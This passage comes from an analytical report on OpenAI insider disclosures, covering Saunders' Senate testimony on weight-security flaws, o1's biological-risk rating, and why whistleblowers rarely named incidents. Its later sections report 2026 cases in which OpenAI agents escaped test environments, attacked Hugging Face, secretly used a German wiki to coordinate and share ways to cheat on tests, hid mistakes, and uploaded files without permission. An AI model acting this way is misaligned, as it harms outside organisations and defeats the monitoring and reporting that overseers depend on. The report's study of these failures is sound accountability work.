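| Leavers had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their equity | He found out when he resigned | Yes, since May 2024 |
| The o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | OpenAI had published it | Yes, for five days |
| AGI could plausibly arrive in three years | It was his own forecast | Other people had made similar forecasts |

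The security claim stands out because it was new and described a fact about OpenAI that other people could check.

### Models that hundreds of engineers could have taken

Saunders testified that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority. In his written testimony, he said that while he worked there, vulnerabilities would have allowed him or "hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. When he spoke, he said "employees" instead of "engineers".

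A model's weights are stored in files. Someone who copies them can run the model on other computers, where the company can't watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the product. A thief with enough skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. At the hearing, Harris made a similar point about companies that release their weights on purpose, telling the senators that "you never get them back".

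Flaws that help dishonest employees can also help outsiders. A hacker who takes over an engineer's account can do whatever that engineer could do, and if hundreds of accounts give access to the weights, the hacker needs only one.

Stealing GPT-4 would probably have hurt OpenAI's business more than the public. Rosie Campbell thought even the early version tested in India posed no great risk. Saunders was more worried about later models. He told the senators that OpenAI would need to "nail security" before it had models that could help novices make biological weapons. Otherwise, someone could steal such a model before the company knew what it could do. He also described a scenario in which a foreign government steals an advanced system before anyone understands its dangers, and two countries each fear what the other might do with it.

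Saunders left out most of what an investigator would need. He didn't describe the flaws, say when they began or ended, or say whether he had found them or heard about them from a colleague. He also didn't say whether managers knew about them or whether anyone had used them to steal a model.

His mention of GPT-4 narrows the dates a little. OpenAI had the model by the summer of 2022 and Saunders left in February 2024, so at least one of the vulnerable periods must have fallen partly within those roughly eighteen months. That range is still too wide for an outsider to match the period to any known event.

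Saunders may have had good reasons to be vague. His duty of confidentiality to OpenAI continued after he left, and a detailed description could have helped a thief if the company hadn't fixed every flaw. But perhaps he could have given dates, as Shane Jones did, without helping anyone exploit the flaws.

No other insider appears to have publicly confirmed the flaws. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 security memo comes closest, but it was about foreign thieves rather than OpenAI's engineers. He and Saunders were also on the same team and may have influenced each other. Outside the AI companies, the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, gave a 2024 talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His view makes Saunders' claim more believable but isn't evidence of a specific flaw at OpenAI.

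### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the security claim directly. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, one of the news reports that repeated the claim, includes no reply from the company. OpenAI had publicly described its defences several times before the hearing.

In 2023, while Saunders still worked at OpenAI, the company wrote in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that it was continuing to invest in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights. The statement shows that OpenAI recognised the danger of theft by its own staff. Security flaws don't prove the statement false, because a company can invest in security and still have them.

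OpenAI gave much more detail in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which it published on 5 June 2024, about four months after Saunders left. Employees who wanted access to storage holding model weights had to apply through an internal system called AccessManager and get approval from more than one person. The permission expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI's network also blocked outgoing traffic to any destination that wasn't on an approved list. The company said its own testers and a leading outside security firm had tried to break into its research systems.

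These controls address the kind of theft that Saunders described, but he was talking about people bypassing access controls. Requiring several approvals wouldn't stop an engineer who had found a way in without asking. The limits on outgoing traffic would help more, because a thief who reached the files would still have to get them out of the network. OpenAI didn't say when it introduced each control, so its description of June 2024 and Saunders' account of earlier years could both be accurate.

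The day before the hearing, OpenAI published the results of a 90-day review by its board's safety and security committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the company was expanding "internal information segmentation", which limits how much any one employee can access, and hiring more people to watch for intruders around the clock. It presented these as improvements and mentioned no past flaw. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

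Saunders said security was poor because OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt a safer system if it meant extra work for researchers or slowed them down. OpenAI acknowledged the same tension in its June post, where it wrote that researchers needed enough access to be productive and that it was sometimes "vital to allow exceptions" if other controls made up for them. Both sides agree that security slows research, but they disagree about whether OpenAI was willing to accept the delay.

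### Why the flaws count as a hazard

The flaws are best classed as a concealed hazard, because Saunders described what his colleagues could have done but didn't allege that anyone had done it.

This classification is weakest on what OpenAI knew. Saunders' complaint that security "was not prioritized" suggests that managers chose to put other work first, but a flaw can also last long because nobody notices it. If OpenAI discovered the holes only at the end and closed them quickly, it would deserve less blame. An email or a ticket from the security team would settle this.

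A defender of OpenAI could add that hardly any company announces its security holes, and that doing so before fixing them would be reckless. That is a good reason to stay silent until a flaw is fixed but a weaker one afterwards, particularly for a company that had publicly described protecting its weights as part of managing catastrophic risk.

Evidence that someone had used one of the flaws would establish an actual breach rather than a risk of one. No theft is known, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. OpenAI's ability to detect a theft would have depended on the quality of its access logs at the time, and Saunders didn't discuss them.

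### The o1 claim and OpenAI's own report

Saunders warned about a current product, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. He called it "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

OpenAI (2024) had already published this in its o1 system card of 12 September, where it wrote that o1-preview and o1-mini, the two versions it was releasing, could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". Saunders' wording is so close that he almost certainly took it from the card. He had left OpenAI seven months before the launch and didn't claim any inside knowledge of the tests.

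OpenAI's evaluators had asked the models long questions about making biological threats, graded the answers, and compared them with those of verified experts. They also examined how experts did on the questions. The company rated the risk medium, a level at which its Preparedness Framework allowed release. It had rated GPT-4o low in the same area a month earlier, so o1 was the first model to be rated medium there, at least among OpenAI's models. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported the medium rating the day before the hearing.

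Saunders repeated the finding accurately but left out OpenAI's qualifications. The company called the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It also wrote that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, since that takes laboratory skills a model can't replace. A senator who heard only the testimony could have thought o1 was more dangerous than OpenAI's results supported. But OpenAI also wrote that the result might be an early sign of what later models could do, and this was Saunders' point too. He used o1's result as an example of an ability that developers might miss without rigorous testing.

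The statement therefore revealed nothing about o1. It told senators about a risk that the company had already disclosed in a long technical document.

### Was speed more important than rigour?

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some kinds of safety testing, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He did not name any occasion when this happened. He left before OpenAI launched GPT-4o and o1, so he could not have seen the final preparations for either.

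Under questioning, Saunders said he thought OpenAI would often choose a release date and start telling customers about it before deciding how much safety work to do. He said that decision was subject to "office politics". His account matches what unnamed sources had told the Washington Post about the fixed launch date of GPT-4o. This is a process concern, since he did not tie it to a particular model, but an investigator could test it by comparing the dates of promises to customers with the dates of safety plans.

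The o1 system card gives better evidence of how rigorous the testing was than the testimony does. METR, which tested the models' ability to act on their own, received an earlier version on 26 August but had o1-preview for only six days, from 3 to 9 September. The models did no better than the best public model at the time, but METR said it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on their abilities in the time available.

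OpenAI also ran some of its tests on a nearly finished version of o1-preview, and the final version was better at hacking. It solved 43% of practice challenges for secondary school students, compared with 26.7% for the earlier version. On professional challenges, its score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI kept its rating of the hacking risk at low, but the change shows that tests of an unfinished model can understate the abilities of the released one.

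These details count partly in OpenAI's favour, because it published them itself and let METR test o1 before the launch, which it had not done with GPT-4o. They support Saunders' worry that a hurried test could miss something, but they do not show that this test did.

### A forecast that runs to September 2027

Saunders wrote that it was plausible for someone to build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. As evidence, he cited the company's announcement that its new system had reached gold-medal standard in an international computing contest that he had spent years training for at school. He said significant gaps remained.

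Saunders said only that AGI could plausibly arrive within three years of the hearing, or by September 2027, so he will not have been wrong if it hasn't arrived by then.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders instead said that when he had thought about the question, he saw at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and that it would probably take longer. He linked this estimate to his decision to resign, so he may have made it before February 2024. In that case, the three years would end before September 2027.

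A single forecast of 10% is hard to prove wrong, since it allows for a 90% chance that the event won't happen. Saunders's statement that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar odds was more useful. Toner likewise testified that many people at the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in ten or twenty years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. Outsiders could have checked these claims by surveying the staff.

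### What the other insiders added

Toner gave the most specific account of an event that afternoon. She testified that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to "tens of thousands of users in India" without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. That figure gives a rough size for the test, but Toner introduced it as something the press had reported, so it isn't clear whether she learned it while she was a director.

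Toner revealed more when Hawley asked about her earlier statement that Sam Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said one process she had in mind was the Deployment Safety Board, along with "this breach by Microsoft". Her answer connects the directors' general complaint about Altman's honesty with the test in India. She didn't tell the senators what Altman had said about the test, or when.

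Hawley also read out Altman's 2023 assurance to the same subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before any release. Toner said this could accurately describe the company's activities, but for her the question was how much testing was enough and who decided.

Harris said that both of his former teams at Meta, on civic integrity and responsible AI, no longer existed. Mitchell described how hard it was for an employee in the industry to find out when a disclosure would count as whistleblowing and when it would break a nondisclosure agreement, which she had to work out for herself.

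### What the oath changed

Blumenthal had the witnesses swear to tell the truth before they spoke. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the hearing can go to prison for perjury. Saunders therefore took a greater risk than someone who speaks anonymously to a newspaper, which is a good reason to think he believed what he said about the security flaws.

However, an oath can't make a belief correct. If a colleague had told Saunders about the flaws and exaggerated, he could have repeated the exaggeration honestly. The oath also has little bearing on his views about rigour and the arrival of AGI, because a sincere but poor forecast isn't perjury.

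The oath didn't free the witnesses from their contracts either. Toner told Hawley she would answer as fully as she could without breaching confidentiality. Saunders may have felt the same limits, though he didn't mention them.

OpenAI had no lawyer at the hearing to challenge Saunders, as it would have in court, so only the senators could ask him for details. Seven senators questioned the witnesses in five-minute turns, and none asked Saunders about the flaws. They asked him about Leike's resignation, whistleblowers, staff incentives, innovation and the arrival of AGI, and spent much of the rest of the session on faked images, elections and harm to children.

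*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended the hearing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, covers the witnesses' recommendations on whistleblowers, government expertise and independent testing, but not the claim that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4.

### What the subcommittee did next

No public record shows that the subcommittee pursued the security claim. Senators often send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and they could easily have asked Saunders for dates that way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing lists the witnesses' testimony but no such questions. Staff may have contacted him or OpenAI privately.

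Five senators had asked OpenAI about its cybersecurity in July 2024, in a letter posted on a U.S. Senate website. Saunders' testimony gave the subcommittee a reason to ask again and to request the results of the break-in tests that OpenAI had described in June.

Congress can move faster than this. In September 2025, Hawley demanded documents from Altman two days after parents testified about ChatGPT's alleged dangers to their children, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). The parents described harm to particular children, which is easier to investigate than an undated flaw that nobody is known to have used. Politics may also have played a part in 2024. The hearing was seven weeks before an election in which Blumenthal's party lost control of the Senate, and with it the chair of the subcommittee.

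Blumenthal (2026) returned to OpenAI's security almost two years after the hearing, in a letter to Altman dated 9 September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in by the company's AI agents. He cited new evidence that the agents had gone further than OpenAI first disclosed, including by hijacking public websites to coordinate with each other. He also objected that the company had reportedly restricted independent auditing of what went wrong.

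## Why so few disclosures named an incident

Most of the insiders who went public between 2023 and 2025 described few or no specific incidents. William Saunders, for example, described holes in OpenAI's security but no theft. Only two of the main disclosures exposed a concealed incident: the GPT-4 test in India and the 2023 break-in at OpenAI. There are at least six possible explanations, and several could be true at once. We would expect to see something different in the cases under each one.

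| Possible explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models were weak, so there was little to report | Insiders name more incidents as models become more capable |
| Safety researchers see budgets and reviews more than events | Events that all the staff know about come out quickly |
| Contracts and fear for equity kept people quiet | People who refuse to sign, or hide their names, reveal more |
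| Insiders withheld details to protect secrets or avoid helping attackers | They leave out technical details but still give dates |
| The law protects reports of crimes, not of risks | Insiders allege breaches of law and go to officials |
| The most specific reports went to regulators in confidence | Official cases later reveal events that were new to the public |

### Weak models and the record of 2026

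AI models could do much less in 2023 and 2024 than they can now, so there may have been little to report. Rosie Campbell's testimony that the early GPT-4 tested in India posed no great risk supports this. OpenAI's September 2026 list of six cases of model misbehaviour, such as hiding mistakes or uploading files without permission, also supports it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest case to October 2025. That is later than every disclosure in the timeline, though OpenAI may not have looked as hard for older cases.

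A break-in, however, doesn't require a capable model. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that the hacker apparently got no training data, algorithms or customer data, so OpenAI could argue that even this event was minor. Some employees thought it was serious, but they didn't tell the public either.

In 2026, months after two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about weak security and monitoring during model tests, the company's models got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity" by early October. Staff acting on their own were not the first to make any of these events public. If insiders had named few incidents in earlier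 years only because few had happened, they should have named many in 2026.

| Event | Who made it public first | What staff added |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | Nothing known before the announcement |
| Agents' use of a German wiki, from May 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Unnamed employees said OpenAI had known for weeks |
| Similar activity on other websites | Outside researchers | Nothing known |
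| Six further cases of misbehaviour | OpenAI | Researchers spoke for the company |

Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced a breach. The wiki case, in which OpenAI's agents had turned a little-used German site into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests, took longer to emerge. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits there in late August. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that they had no tip and were searching the open web.

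Reuters based *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) on this research and on accounts from two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but that denial doesn't address the claim about executives. It also said that the case resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

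Like the test in India, the wiki case is a concealed incident, because OpenAI knew about it and didn't tell the public. Outsiders found more sites within days. Fortune (2026) reported some that Von Arx's group had identified, and Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

Insiders reported little dangerous behaviour by the models themselves in 2023 and 2024, probably because early models were weak. That doesn't explain why outsiders were still the first to report such behaviour once it had become common.

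### What safety researchers get to see

Most of the insiders worked on safety and complained about what they dealt with every day. Jan Leike wrote about computing power, the unnamed GPT-4o testers talked about their schedule, and Miles Brundage objected to limits on what he could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and had heard about the missing approval in India secondhand.

The break-in is the best evidence against this explanation. OpenAI's executives told employees about it in April 2023, when Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo all worked there, but there is no sign that any of them mentioned it publicly before the New York Times did fifteen months later.

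OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three then asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, make sure people can monitor its models, and protect open debate, but they disclosed no new incident.

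### Why a general complaint is safer

The exit agreements explain some of the silence. Kokotajlo, who named an incident, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who alluded to one, both said they had refused to sign theirs. The people who revealed the break-in did so anonymously. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, because the accounts of India, the break-in and the GPT-4o tests all appeared within two months of OpenAI dropping most of its non-disparagement terms.

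Few disclosures named an incident even after OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. Brundage, Campbell and Steven Adler all left the company later in 2024, and none of them exposed a concealed incident. So the ban on criticism can't have been the only obstacle.

The ordinary confidentiality agreement fits the pattern better. It lets former employees say that OpenAI neglects security, but probably not what a hacker copied. A detailed account also makes an anonymous source easier to identify, since fewer people knew the details.

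Confidentiality did not stop Kokotajlo from describing the test in India. He was still bound by it at the time, and there is no public sign that OpenAI acted against him.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Current employees risk their jobs as well as their equity. The dismissals OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 are evidence of how great that risk is, though the two sides disagree about what happened.

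OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information. It did not link the dismissals to METR, the outside evaluator that Korbak dealt with, or to the Hugging Face investigation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The second statement suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint, which is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told Forlini.

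OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Bloomberg reported that some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan.

The researchers answered in their letter and in posts on X:

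- Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason aloud, put nothing in writing and didn't say which of his communications with METR had been wrong. In the letter, the three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
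- Wang said that she could still open the executive's email because OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked.

All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information. They also said colleagues were repeating an allegation about a board-level memo, and that the company had never raised that allegation with them.

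Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. But an employee deciding whether to speak may know little more than outsiders do. Three safety researchers lost their jobs in the same week, and the company hasn't explained publicly which rule each of them broke or how. Given that evidence, it's reasonable for employees to have some fear of speaking, even if OpenAI had good grounds.

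The fear is probably stronger for some kinds of speech than for others. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, and there is no public sign that the company punished any of them for it. Wang had coined the term "pacing", but she says OpenAI cited the executive's email as its reason for dismissing her. Aschenbrenner lost his job in 2024 after sending a document to outside researchers. An employee could reasonably conclude from these cases that calling for a slowdown is fairly safe but passing on details is not. That would lead to many complaints about process and few about incidents.

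The three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even so, a month later, five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices described them to Reuters. AsiaOne published the story as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### Details that insiders withheld by choice

Some insiders held back because they thought publicity could do harm. Shane Jones was vague about how he bypassed DALL-E 3's safeguards but gave exact dates for his reports, as someone worried only about misuse would. Saunders gave no dates for OpenAI's security flaws, so caution about attackers explains only part of his vagueness.

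Safety researchers can also have professional reasons for secrecy. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had no motive to leak the story in The Information because it undermined their efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits to AI designs that people can't monitor. Publicity about such designs made agreement harder to reach.

This explanation works best for hazards, where a description could help an attacker. It works badly for the test in India, because telling the public that Microsoft had skipped a safety review would not have helped anyone steal or misuse a model.

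### Reports to officials and employers

Most insiders spoke to reporters or posted online, where the law protects them least, so legal protection was probably not the main influence on them. If it had been, they would have alleged crimes and gone to officials, as whoever filed the anonymous SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts did. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and doubted that any should.

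The gap in the law may have kept some people silent. But it doesn't explain why those who did speak were vague, because a general complaint to a newspaper has no more legal protection than a precise one.

Officials may also hold specific reports that the public can't see. On 7 September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but wouldn't say when, according to Nolan. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The company, not an employee, filed this report, and may have done so only after Reuters published its story. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

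No insider's report to a regulator in 2023 or 2024 is publicly known to have led to an official case that revealed a previously unknown event. If regulators had received many detailed reports, some should have led to such cases. But agencies often keep their cases confidential, so this is only modest evidence against the explanation that insiders took the details to regulators. California's attorney general is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of reports from AI staff in 2027, which may let outsiders count some of those reports.

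The known cases suggest that insiders usually warn their employer first. Jones went to his managers, Aschenbrenner to colleagues and then the board, and the two employees in 2026 to top executives. The people who spoke to Reuters said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These are only the cases that reporters later learned about, but they show that specific warnings can circulate inside a company for years without reaching the public.

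### Are complaints about process worth less?

A critic of vague disclosures can cite the official response in 2026. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both acted only after the attacks. The 2024 complaints about process had led to little more than letters from senators and a hearing. Investigators can request the records of an attack, but they would struggle to identify records showing that a company cares too little about safety.

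OpenAI seems to have responded more to events than to warnings. Employees had been complaining about security for years before the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

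The best argument for complaints about process is that they can come before the damage, as the two employees' emails did. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that they thought OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Reporters saw the messages, so this evidence doesn't depend on what anyone remembered after the attacks.

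OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the same story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). He added that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

The emails match what later went wrong. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Koch and his co-authors are more critical and argue that OpenAI failed to monitor the agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking out of their confinement to work together.

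Even so, a warning that came true is easy to overrate, because large companies receive many warnings and reporters look for the ones that preceded a disaster. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails warned of harm that never occurred, or whether the measures these two employees wanted would have stopped the attacks.

The public warnings of 2024 match the events of 2026 much less closely.

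| Warning in 2024 | Closest match in 2026 | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike said that security and monitoring needed more effort | Models got out of their test environments | Same subject, but he described no particular weakness |
| Saunders said that hundreds of staff could have taken OpenAI's models | Staff with access to its code could see details of many projects | Both concern wide internal access, but only he alleged access to the models |
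| Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies | Prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room | The case has a foreign link, but no known theft of weights |
| Unnamed testers said that a launch date had squeezed the GPT-4o tests | Executives wanted tests to move quickly so that models came out on time | Similar pressure, but the earlier complaint wasn't about containing models |

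The 2026 accounts give some support to Saunders' claim. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, the people told Reuters. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository doesn't contain model weights. The accounts make it more believable that internal access was loose, but they don't confirm that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, echoed Saunders when he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

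The recorder case is closer to Aschenbrenner's fear of foreign spying. According to a court filing, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge doesn't include taking model weights, and it remains an allegation.

None of these four warnings predicted that models would leave their test environments and attack other organisations. Some of the insiders described OpenAI putting the release date first, a habit that seems to have lasted. Their complaints were therefore useful as a description of the company, but they didn't identify a particular failure to prevent.

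A complaint about process is most useful when it identifies something a manager could change. A complaint that "safety culture" has taken second place to products is hard to act on. Poor monitoring during a particular set of tests is much easier to check, and the remedy is fairly obvious. The employees who sent the emails in 2026 had been this specific, but they had to rely on the executives who wanted the tests finished quickly.

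In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company says it will publish simple cases within six business days, and that employees can appeal to senior leadership if they want a case disclosed and are overruled. The procedure covers misbehaviour that may already have happened, so an employee worried only about weak monitoring would have no incident to report and would still have to persuade the company to act.
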